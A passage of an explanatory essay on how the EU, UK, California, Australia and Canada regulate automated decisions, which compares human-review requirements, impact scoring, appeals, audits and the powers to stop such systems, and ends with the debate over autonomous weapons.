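Another Dutch case could extend the rule from losing work to everyday pay. In a collective action published by Rechtspraak, *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a foundation claims that Uber also breaks Article 22 when its software sets a driver's payment for each trip and chooses who gets the trip. The payment for a single trip may be too small to count as a significant effect, but the same system sets the thousands of payments that make up a driver's income. If courts considered each payment separately, a deployer could avoid the rule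 by dividing one large decision into many small ones.

### Permission with safeguards

Some countries outside the EU have rules similar to Article 22. Nigeria's Data Protection Act 2023, for instance, gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions made by software alone, according to Nairametrics. Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has since replaced it with a more permissive rule.

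The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 inserted Articles 22A to 22D into the UK's version of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679*). The articles had not yet come into force in late January 2026, but Mills & Reeve described the new framework as current law in November. A deployer may now make significant decisions by software alone, as long as it tells the people affected about the decisions, lets them make representations and contest the result, and gives them access to human intervention.

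The old restrictions mostly survive for sensitive data. A British agency that used health records to decide a disability claim by software alone would need either the claimant's explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and a contract or law that justified the decision. Deployers also can't use software alone for decisions if they process the data under recognised legitimate interests, a new legal basis that covers purposes such as preventing crime and responding to emergencies.

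For most other decisions, companies can now rely on the ordinary legitimate interests test, which lets them process data for their own purposes unless the interests of the people affected outweigh those purposes. Mills & Reeve point out that this wouldn't have made Uber's system lawful, because Uber would still have needed the safeguards. But a company that offered drivers an explanation and a prompt human review could suspend them automatically in Britain without meeting one of the EU's three exceptions.

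Whether drivers are worse off under the British rule depends mostly on the human review, because under both systems many people reach a human only after the decision has taken effect. A driver in Britain who gets an answer the next morning may be better protected than one in France who nominally consented to the software and waits a month. The stronger objection to the British change is that it shifts the burden from the deployer to the people affected. The deployer no longer has to establish that an exception applies before it begins, as it would under a ban, and people who don't complain may never learn whether the safeguards work.

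The new British law also defines "based solely on automated processing", the phrase that causes the most trouble in Europe. It covers any decision made without "meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of someone's character, circumstances or behaviour. The act doesn't define "meaningful". In AI guidance written under the earlier law, the Information Commissioner's Office said reviewers must weigh the software's recommendation, consider other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it.

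With Parliament's approval, the Secretary of State may make regulations stating that particular kinds of case do or don't have meaningful human involvement. A minister could help people facing these decisions by declaring that approving a refusal without reading it doesn't count. But a minister could also treat a whole class of hurried reviews as meaningful involvement, and the people affected would then lose the safeguards for automated decisions.

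### A person has to confirm the result

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. According to the National Law Review, the act covers decisions by most private and public employers to discipline or dismiss workers.

An employer may not rely solely on an automated system for such a decision. If it relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the result, using the data behind the system's output or other relevant information, such as personnel files and examples of the employee's work. The employer must tell the employee that it relied primarily on a system and that a human confirmed the decision. The employee can then ask for a description of the data the system used. The employer may not punish her for using these rights.

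Corroboration puts a human in the loop before the decision takes effect, which European law usually doesn't require when an exception applies. That person has to consult some evidence, not just sign, but a weakness is that the act apparently lets the employer choose which evidence. Suppose a warehouse system recommends dismissing a woman because her faulty scanner recorded long breaks. A manager who checks the same scanner records will confirm the mistake, while one who asks her supervisor or looks at the number of parcels she packed would probably discover it.

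The act is also weak on enforcement. An employee can't sue under it for her own lost wages or emotional distress. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors do most of the enforcing. Employees can bring a claim on the state's behalf, but the civil penalty is only $500 per violation, plus some other remedies such as court orders. A large employer might find that cheaper than paying managers to check files properly. A bill in the US Congress would let workers sue for actual losses or for up to $20,000 per violation, and twice as much for deliberate or repeated violations, but it has little support.

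The act also excludes gig workers, the people most likely to be managed by software. It would not protect a Californian driver in the same position as the French Uber drivers.

### Opting out

Customers and job applicants in California may get a different kind of protection under the state's consumer privacy law. In 2025, the California Privacy Protection Agency adopted regulations covering businesses that use software to replace, or substantially replace, human judgement in significant decisions, including those about loans, housing, education, jobs and healthcare. Businesses already using such software had until 1 January 2027 to comply.

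A business has to tell people about the software before using it on them, let them opt out, and explain on request how it used the software in their case. It needn't offer the opt-out if people can appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. Nor must it offer one for some decisions about admissions, hiring and the allocation of work, if the software works as intended and doesn't unlawfully discriminate.

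An opt-out can protect someone before any harm occurs, whereas an appeal comes afterwards. But an opt-out is only useful if the alternative is tolerable. A woman who needs a flat this week may accept the software's judgement if a human will take a month to read her application. The regulations apply to businesses but not to public agencies, so they wouldn't help someone whose benefits the state had stopped.

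The agency's definition of human involvement is more useful than the opt-out itself. It requires the reviewer to know how to interpret the software's output, to analyse it alongside any other relevant information, and to have the authority to change the decision. If the reviewer doesn't meet all three conditions, the software still counts as substantially replacing human judgement, as it would if an official approved four hundred refusals a day without opening a file.

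### Telling the public

From 10 December 2026, Australian privacy law requires organisations to disclose some of their automated decisions. According to Legal 500's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* (2026), this applies when an organisation has arranged for a computer program to make a decision or to do something substantially and directly related to making it. The program must use personal information, and the decision must be one that could reasonably be expected to significantly affect someone's rights or interests.

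The organisation then has to describe, in its privacy policy, the kinds of personal information the program uses, the kinds of decisions it makes alone and the kinds it only helps to make. The regulator's examples include decisions about recruitment, credit, housing assistance and the price of essential goods. Organisations can withhold confidential commercial information if publishing it could harm their business, but not merely to avoid criticism. A breach can lead to civil penalties.

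This rule covers more systems than Article 22 does. It can apply even to a spreadsheet with formulas, and an organisation can't avoid it by having a person make the formal decision. The duty also falls on the deployer, even if its supplier didn't explain the product.

But the duty to disclose does little for a refused claimant. A privacy policy describes kinds of decisions, so she can learn that an agency uses software to assess claims, but not why the agency refused hers. The duty doesn't entitle her to a human decision or an appeal. It is more useful to journalists, researchers and campaigners, who can ask why an agency automated a decision. Nobody publicly debated Robodebt's method until people had begun receiving debt notices.

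Earlier transparency duties had worked badly. iTnews reports that Australia's information regulator examined the websites of 23 agencies that had legal authority to automate decisions. Only four disclosed that they did. Nine others mentioned automated decisions without confirming whether they made any, and none published a policy on how they used the technology. The regulator had checked them against an existing scheme for publishing government information, so agencies may need more than another duty to publish.

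Australia is making automated decisions more visible, but it has also considered allowing many more of them. As introduced, the bill to reform the National Disability Insurance Scheme allowed computers to make "evaluative determinations", which its explanatory notes describe as involving the exercise of a discretion, an evaluative judgement or the formation of a state of mind. Such decisions involve much more than adding up points. In the Pintarich case, judges had doubted whether an agency could make a decision without a human mental process. Legislation like this can settle that doubt by treating the computer's output as if a person had formed the necessary view.

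Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, objected that the bill would automate decisions that normally call for human judgement. He also thought it would make automated decisions about disability support harder to review. His second objection seems more serious. When a law requires an official to be satisfied that support is reasonable, a court can ask what she considered, but it is much less clear what a court should examine when the law treats a program as satisfied.

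Parliament passed an amended version of the bill in August 2026. The government has also asked the Attorney-General to lead work on a general framework for automated decisions in federal agencies.

### Oversight of high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act also requires providers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, whether or not the software decides alone. This category includes many systems used for credit scoring, recruitment and access to public benefits. The people overseeing a system should be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, override or ignore its output, and stop it. Deployers must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

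The AI Act's human oversight requirements would help with a common problem under Article 22 of the GDPR, where a deployer has a reviewer but hasn't equipped her to review anything. But the Act doesn't generally require a human to approve each decision. A supervisor who can stop a benefits system may be enough, even if individual claimants are refused before she sees their cases. Experiments on human review have also found that the right training and controls don't ensure that a reviewer catches errors.

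These duties were to apply from August 2026. In July the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as employment and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, Article 22 remains the EU's main general protection for someone refused by an automated decision.

### A reviewer in name only

The word "solely" in Article 22 gives deployers an obvious way to avoid it. Suppose an agency's software refuses 10,000 claims a year and the agency hires an official to click "approve" on each refusal. On a literal reading, the decisions are no longer based solely on automated processing, so the ban doesn't apply. The duties to explain the logic and to let claimants contest the decision depend on the same condition, so the agency could avoid those too.

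European regulators addressed fake human involvement before the GDPR took effect. Under the Article 29 Data Protection Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), a deployer can't use it to avoid Article 22. Oversight has to be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The Dutch data protection authority took the same view in draft guidance in 2025.

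Courts have also applied Article 22 where a person was formally involved in the decision. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal heard a case brought by drivers whom Uber had removed for alleged fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed their cases. The court held that Uber had not shown that this involvement was much more than symbolic, so Article 22 applied. The SCHUFA ruling prevents companies from avoiding Article 22 through a related arrangement, in which one company produces a decisive score and another company's employee signs the refusal.

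Legislators have since chosen triggers that are harder to avoid. The table below compares what would happen under each if an official approved every result without reading it.

| Rule | When it applies | Effect of an official who approves everything unread |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 22 | The decision is based solely on automated processing | Regulators and courts should still treat the decision as automated |
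| UK, Articles 22A–22D | There is no meaningful human involvement | The safeguards still apply, unless a minister's regulations provide otherwise |
| California, SB 947 | The employer relies solely or primarily on the system | The employer breaks the law, because nobody has corroborated the result |
| Australia, disclosure duty | A program makes the decision or does something substantially and directly related to it | The duty applies, but the person gets no review |

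The fine against Uber is a weak test of these answers because the authority found that no human took part. Cases are harder when an official glances at each file and occasionally changes something. The law can require her involvement to be meaningful, but someone then has to prove whether it was.

The time a reviewer spends on a claim is better evidence of whether she considered it than her record of overrides, because a careful reviewer of excellent software might also approve everything. If she spends 20 seconds on each claim and the doctors' letters usually run to several pages, she can't have considered them. An investigator can also ask whether she could see the evidence or only the result, and whether her managers penalised her for working slowly.

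Deployers hold nearly all of this evidence. Under the GDPR's accountability principle, a deployer must be able to show that it follows the regulation's basic rules, and a regulator can ask for its records. Legal 500 advises Australian organisations that rely on human oversight to test whether reviewers question the output or just approve it, and to keep logs of their reviews. But if an agency tells a claimant that an official reviewed the refusal of her claim, she may have to go to a regulator or a court to find out whether the official did anything, and until then the agency can deny that she has any right to an explanation.

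## Which decisions may be automated, and under what safeguards?

Where the law lets an agency automate its refusals, the agency still has to decide whether it should. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, argue that before asking whether the software is accurate and fair, the agency should ask what entitles the people who control the software to make such decisions at all. They call this the question of *legitimacy*.

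### Who is entitled to decide

Suppose you would manage your friend's money better than she does. That doesn't entitle you to take over her bank account. Stone and Mittelstadt use this example to separate the question of who may hold power from how they should use it and for what ends. Accuracy, fairness and efficiency concern how people use power, so a company that proves its software is accurate and unbiased has not yet shown that it should be making decisions about anyone.

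Many organizations that automate decisions are already entitled to make them. An employer may hire and dismiss people under laws that a parliament has passed, and Stone and Mittelstadt don't think it needs new permission whenever it changes its methods. They are concerned with power that automation creates or transfers. When American judges began to consult COMPAS, its maker, Northpointe, gained influence over who went to jail, which only the state had held before. A contractor's programmer at a benefits agency makes policy when she decides how the system treats a missing doctor's letter, though no voter or minister authorized her to do so.

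The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich has objected that AI creates no new need for legitimacy when an institution was already coercing people without AI. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that the need arises because a new party has power over people, or an old party has a new kind of power, whether or not the amount of coercion changes. This is persuasive about Northpointe, but it is hard to separate new power from ordinary outside influence, since an agency that hires consultants to design a paper form also gives outsiders some influence. It seems to matter most whether officials understood and approved the outsiders' choices.

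Stone and Mittelstadt consider three possible sources of the entitlement. One is consent, which is valid only if it is informed and voluntary. People often don't know that software is judging them, and a claimant who needs an income can't take her claim to a rival agency. People with the least money usually have the fewest alternatives, so they are the most likely to face a system without having validly agreed to it. Consent might legitimise a shop's discount scheme, but it would rarely legitimise a high-stakes decision.

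Another candidate is *public reason*, the philosopher John Rawls's idea that those in power must justify the basic rules of society with reasons that no reasonable person would reject. Such reasons can support equality before the law, but they don't settle the detailed choices that designers face. For example, reasonable people disagree about how many harmless defendants a court may detain to prevent one crime.

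Stone and Mittelstadt are most hopeful about democratic authorisation as a source of legitimacy. On this view, power is troubling because it makes some people the superiors of others, but citizens remain equals if each has the same influence over who gets power and within what limits. Citizens can have this influence without voting on a model's thresholds. Parliaments already license insurers, set their capital requirements and forbid discrimination, then leave them to work out the premiums. No real democracy gives its citizens equal influence, so Stone and Mittelstadt treat legitimacy as a matter of degree.

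This helps to explain what was wrong with Robodebt. Australians had elected the government that ran it, but no law allowed the department to raise debts from averaged income, so it had no right to raise them, regardless of how many were wrong. Legal authority isn't enough, however. Australia's rules bind aged care officials to an algorithm's result, which may still be absurd. Private vendors raise a harder problem, because the laws that let an employer choose its staff were not written for a company that screens applicants for many employers at once.

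*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) uses "legitimacy" differently, to mean that the people under some power recognise it as rightful. Stone and Mittelstadt warn that the public can be mistaken about whether a power is rightful, because people stop questioning systems they depend on and tend to believe that computers are objective. But recognition matters in practice. Flint's residents rejected a model even though it was good at finding dangerous pipes.

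### What makes a decision suitable

Ivanov (2022), in *Automated decision-making*, would leave humans out of the loop for quick, standardised and frequent decisions in a well-defined setting, where a mistake does little harm. He wants a human in or on the loop for complex decisions with uncertain outcomes and serious ethical issues. He would also have people make decisions that require great transparency, but this is doubtful as a general rule. A published rule that awards benefit at twelve points is much easier to check than an assessor's overall impression of a file.

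The renewal of a parking permit fits Ivanov's description well. Most disputed decisions fit it only partly, because the reasons for and against automating them tend to occur together:

- **Volume.** An agency saves the most by automating decisions that it makes in large numbers, but an error in the software then reaches the most people. High volume is a good reason to automate only if the agency can find errors early.
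- **Cost of delay.** People who urgently need an answer gain the most from a fast one. They also lose the most if the fast answer is wrong.
- **Stakes and reversibility.** An agency can restore a payment in a minute, but it can't give back the flat that the claimant lost in the meantime. Whether a decision is reversible therefore depends on her savings as well as on the agency's computer.
- **Discretion.** If the right answer often turns on facts that no rule lists, software that applies fixed rules will often get it wrong. This matters less when little is at stake.
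- **Another decision-maker.** A customer whom one shop's fraud filter rejects can try the shop next door. A benefits claimant can't, and nor can a job applicant if every employer in her field uses the same software.

High volume and costly delays increase what an agency could gain from automation, but they don't make a wrongful refusal any less harmful, so the gains and the harm shouldn't be added up as though they were interchangeable. An agency that refuses 50,000 people a year has a stronger financial reason to use software than one that refuses 500, but each wrongly refused person loses just as much.

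The criteria can also justify automating one outcome of a process but not another. A wrongful refusal usually does more harm than a wrongful payment, so an agency may have good reason to automate approvals but not refusals.

### Canada's four levels

Canada's federal government has turned criteria like these into a score. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department has to assess any system that makes administrative decisions about people, or helps officials make them, before using it. Staff fill in the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire whose May 2026 version has 65 questions about risks and 41 about precautions. The answers place the system in one of four levels.

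| Level | Share of maximum score | Typical effects | Who makes the final decision | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Reversible and brief | Software may | No special approval |
| II | 26–50% | Probably reversible, short-term | Software may | No special approval |
| III | 51–75% | Hard to reverse, ongoing | A person | The department's deputy head |
| IV | 76–100% | Irreversible, perpetual | A person | The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

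The last two columns follow the directive's 2023 text. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, amendments in June 2025 strengthened transparency, testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials. Under the current tool, the extent of human involvement still depends on the impact level.

Suppose a department wants software to decide disability claims, using medical and tax records. Its staff arrive at these invented scores:

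| Risk area | Score | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 12 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 8 | 15 |
| Decision | 6 | 8 |
| Impact | 34 | 52 |
| Data | 30 | 55 |
| Total | 99 | 169 |

The total is 99 out of a possible 169, or 58.6%. That puts the system in Level III, so a person has to make the final decision on every claim.

The department then answers the questions about precautions, such as whether it consulted the people affected, keeps audit trails and offers a way to appeal. These are worth up to 77 points. A department that gets at least 80% of them, which means 62 points, may deduct 15% from its risk score. Here that gives

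0.85 × 99 = 84.15,

which is 49.8% of 169. The system drops to Level II, and the software may now refuse claims by itself. With 61 points for precautions, the department would have got no deduction and would have needed a person for every decision.

Some cut-off for requiring a human decision is unavoidable, but the requirement would be more secure if it depended only on the harm to the claimant. Although precautions make a system safer, an audit trail doesn't make a lost income easier to bear, so it is odd that good records can remove the need for a person to decide.

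A related weakness of the scoring is that impact accounts for only 52 of the 169 points. A system with the worst possible impact score and no other points would reach 31%, which is Level II. No real system would score quite like that, but a low score for simple technology can offset a high score for grave consequences. Robodebt, for example, caused its harm through a simple calculation, dividing annual income by 26 to estimate fortnightly earnings.

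Staff who don't know the answer to a question must also select the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for questions about precautions, since an unknown precaution adds no points, but it can understate risks. A department that hasn't found out how a vendor's model uses sensitive characteristics may get a lower risk score than one that has checked and found a problem.

The assessment is still more useful than a general promise to use software responsibly. The department must complete it at the start of the design, repeat it before launch and publish the final results, so an outsider can see which answers produced the level. At Level II and above, at least one qualified expert must review the system, and the department must publish the review or a summary. A claimants' organisation that disagrees with the impact score can then say which answer it thinks is wrong.

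### Software that may not refuse

A simpler rule is based on outcomes instead of systems. The software may approve a case or queue it for a person, but it may not reject anyone alone. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) adopts a strict form of this rule for humanitarian aid. Its model ranks households in need and builds a queue for human review, and "it may not reject anyone on its own".

Nowak's reason is that one kind of mistake wastes an aid organisation's trip, while the other deprives a family of aid. The rule also helps people who are bad at complaining, because the agency has to send somebody to look before it can refuse a claimant, rather than leaving her to discover and fight the software's mistake.

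Nowak cites figures from Togo's Novissi programme, which used mobile phone data to find the poorest households. In a rural evaluation, the programme missed 53% of those who were eligible. The government's alternative, choosing whole areas, would have missed more, between 55% and 67%. An official reviewing the same phone data would probably not have identified many of the missed households. A ban on automatic rejection helps if the reviewer can learn something new, for example by visiting the household.

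An organisation can also follow this rule in name only. An aid organisation with money for 500 households can rank 2,000 and reject none. If the money runs out at household 500, the other 1,500 get nothing, and most of them may never reach a reviewer. With a fixed budget, a low rank can amount to a refusal. To prevent this, the organisation would have to reserve some money for households that reviewers move up, and make sure reviewers look at some from the bottom of the list. AllotNet provides no evidence of how well people do this, because Nowak has so far trained it only on an invented population.

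Benefits agencies have a different problem, because they should pay everyone who qualifies and human review can delay payment. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 claims a month. Its software approves 7,000 and queues 3,000, but its officials can decide only 2,500. The queue grows by 500 a month and reaches 6,000 after a year. A new claim then waits 6,000 ÷ 2,500 = 2.4 months. Many of the people waiting are entitled to their money, and until they receive it they are no better off than if the agency had wrongly refused them.

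The agency could shorten the queue by letting the software approve doubtful claims. If it approved another 500 a month and a fifth of those were invalid, the queue would stop growing, but the agency would make 100 more wrongful payments every month. These mistakes can harm claimants too, because an agency that later demands its money back can leave an honest person with a debt she didn't know she was running up. The asymmetry protects claimants only if the agency bears the cost of its wrongful approvals, at least where nobody deceived it.

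Officials who see only queued claims may also start to treat queuing as a sign that something is wrong with a claim, much as some clinicians seem to have read a missing prediction as a "no". An agency could guard against this by mixing in claims the software would have approved, without telling officials which they are.

The rule needs adjusting where approval is more dangerous than refusal. Software that wrongly approves a gun licence may get someone killed, while a wrongful refusal deprives the applicant of a hobby. A bank that suspects a thief is emptying an account can't wait until Monday for a person to review the case, so it is reasonable to let software freeze the account for a few hours if a person must then confirm or lift the freeze. The rule's purpose is to prevent software from seriously harming someone before a person has looked at the case, and refusal is the most common way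 that happens but not the only one.

### Testing and publishing before launch

An agency that doesn't check every case can still test the system as a whole. It makes sense to start before launch, by running the software on claims that officials are also deciding and comparing the results.

Such a trial can miss many problems. A system that gets 1% of claims wrong has about a 5% chance of making no errors on 300 test claims (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Rare cases are even easier to miss. If one claimant in a thousand is an amputee, a random sample of 300 claims has about a 74% chance of including none (0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74). The agency would therefore have to deliberately include unusual cases. It would also have to test again after each change to the system. The trials that Australia's aged care department relied on had used earlier versions of its tool.

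Published assessments let outsiders question an agency's plans while it can still change them, but the agency completes the assessments itself. It may underestimate a risk out of optimism, or because its managers have already signed the contract. Canada's peer reviews partly address this problem. Under the 2023 text, the department could pay a contractor to do the review, so publishing the review matters more than having one.

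Notice and explanation help only if people can act on them, so a refusal letter should list whatever the agency found missing. The explanation has to come with the refusal, because few people would ask for reasons when a decision looks final.

### Appeals that nobody makes

Contestation is a challenge by the person subject to a decision, with a real chance of changing it. Abiri argues that it should include an impartial review within a published time limit, and remedies that correct the rule as well as the individual result. The tribunal that set aside individual Robodebt debts had no remedy that corrected the rule, and the department continued as before.

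Agencies often point out that few people appeal. In 2024–25, Australia's aged care system received fewer than one request for review for every thousand assessments. Later, when more people challenged their results, the department changed or set aside over half of the decisions it ruled on. The low rate of appeals doesn't prove that nearly everyone was satisfied, nor does the high rate of success prove that most decisions were wrong.

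Suppose two agencies each refuse 10,000 people and receive 100 appeals, and their reviewers always decide correctly.

| | Accurate agency | Inaccurate agency |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | 60 | 2,000 |
| Appeals from people wrongly refused | 60 | 60 |
| Appeals from people correctly refused | 40 | 40 |
| Successful appeals | 60% | 60% |
| Wrongful refusals that stand | 0 | 1,940 |

The two agencies have identical appeal records, although 0.6% of one agency's refusals are wrong and 20% of the other's are. At the less accurate agency, only 3% of wrongly refused people appeal. This could easily happen, because some people never open the letter, some don't know the decision was wrong, and others are too ill or too busy looking for rent money. People who believe computers don't make mistakes have even less reason to appeal.

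A rise in appeals may mean that decisions have got worse, or that more people have learned how to appeal, for example from a newspaper. An agency that makes appealing easier will receive more appeals even if it is treating people better, so ministers shouldn't judge agencies by how few appeals they receive.

### Audits and the power to stop

An audit can tell the two agencies apart. Suppose each investigates 400 refusals chosen at random from those that nobody appealed. The accurate agency should find no mistakes. The inaccurate one should find about 78, because 1,940 of its 9,900 unappealed refusals are wrong. If each investigation takes two hours, the audit takes 800 hours, compared with 20,000 for investigating all 10,000 refusals.

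The auditors have to investigate the facts of each case, by phoning the employer or the doctor. If they only check that the software followed its rules, they will miss faults like Robodebt's, where the arithmetic was correct. They also need to take extra cases from small groups, for the same reason as in testing. An audit helps the other people the system wronged only if the agency then looks for cases with the same fault and reopens them.

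Someone must also be able to stop an automated system, whether it is an AI agent or ordinary benefits software. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that a responsible director or official couldn't authorise an AI agent without measures that limit its authority and let someone revoke that authority. They propose an independent registry that links each agent to a legally responsible person, with software that checks the agent's authority whenever it acts. They list empirical testing of this design as an open question, so nobody yet knows how well it would work.

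Ministers could have stopped Robodebt at any time, yet they kept it running for almost three years after heavy public criticism. A power to suspend works better if the agency decides beforehand when to use it, for example by committing to stop automatic refusals if an audit finds that more than 3% are wrong. Officials then don't have to choose between admitting a failure and letting the system keep running.

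An agency can also use its power to suspend an automated system only if it has a fallback plan. If it has dismissed its caseworkers, it can't simply switch off the software, because nobody would then get paid. It could keep automatic approvals running while it suspends refusals, or continue existing payments until staff catch up.

### Weapons that choose their targets

Some people hold that no safeguards would be enough to justify automating certain decisions. Criminal punishment is one candidate, because of what punishment expresses about the person punished. The most urgent case is the decision to kill in war.

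News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that a lethal autonomous weapon can select and attack a target without human intervention. A person activates the weapon, and it then responds to what its sensors detect. That person may not know exactly whom or what it will hit, or when and where. Many military drones don't qualify because a remote operator chooses the target. Some autonomous weapons don't use AI.

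The case for banning autonomous weapons starts with the judgements that the laws of war demand. An attacker must distinguish fighters from civilians, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. Whether the expected harm is disproportionate depends on how much the attack matters at that moment, and judging this takes discretion that is hard to write down in advance. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also warns that the effects of these weapons are difficult to predict and limit. The UN human rights office worries about accountability and about armed groups and criminals getting hold of the weapons.

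The case against a ban on autonomous weapons rests mostly on speed and the possibility of greater accuracy. A ship's crew may have seconds to shoot down an incoming missile. An enemy can jam the link between a drone and its operator. Soldiers also kill civilians out of panic, exhaustion or revenge, none of which affects software. If an autonomous weapon killed fewer civilians, insisting on a human decision would lead to more civilian deaths, much as insisting on the less accurate parole board would keep people in prison needlessly. Existing humanitarian law also applies to these weapons, so their users would have legal duties even without a new treaty.

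The argument from accuracy is serious, but it depends on evidence that would be very hard to get. An agency can run its software beside its officials for six months and compare results, but an army can't do the same with killings, and an enemy will try to deceive the weapon in ways that no test included. The other safeguards are even weaker, because a dead civilian can't appeal and investigators may never reach the place where she died. Killing is also irreversible, so it is a poor candidate for automation on almost every criterion except speed.

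Accountability is a weaker reason to ban autonomous weapons than supporters of a ban suggest. A commander who releases such a weapon into a crowded town without knowing whom it will hit has taken a foreseeable risk, and courts could hold him responsible for that. The objections about judgement and irreversibility would remain even if it were always clear whom to punish.

The argument from speed is strongest for missile defence, where the target isn't a person. The ICRC's proposal allows for such defence. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that the proposal would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restrict the rest. This is a sensible line. Software could not choose a person to kill, but it could still hold fire without human approval, and a ship could still defend itself automatically against missiles.

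Governments have not agreed on binding rules for autonomous weapons. In November 2026 they met in Geneva for a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that already covers mines and blinding lasers. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating such rules. About 100 countries wanted them fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

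The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. A group of government experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", as WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports. Both descriptions are fair, because governments have agreed to draft an instrument for the first time in more than a decade of discussion but haven't committed to making it binding.

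Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere. In October, 163 states had voted in a UN General Assembly committee for a resolution calling for negotiations. A group of willing countries could also write a treaty without waiting for consensus, as others did with landmines in 1997. Such a treaty would not bind the military powers that stayed out, and it would be hard to enforce against those that joined, because outsiders often can't tell from public information how far a person was involved in a particular attack. A government accused of using an autonomous weapon could claim that an operator had approved the strike, and inspectors would need the weapon's records to find out whether the operator had time to consider it.
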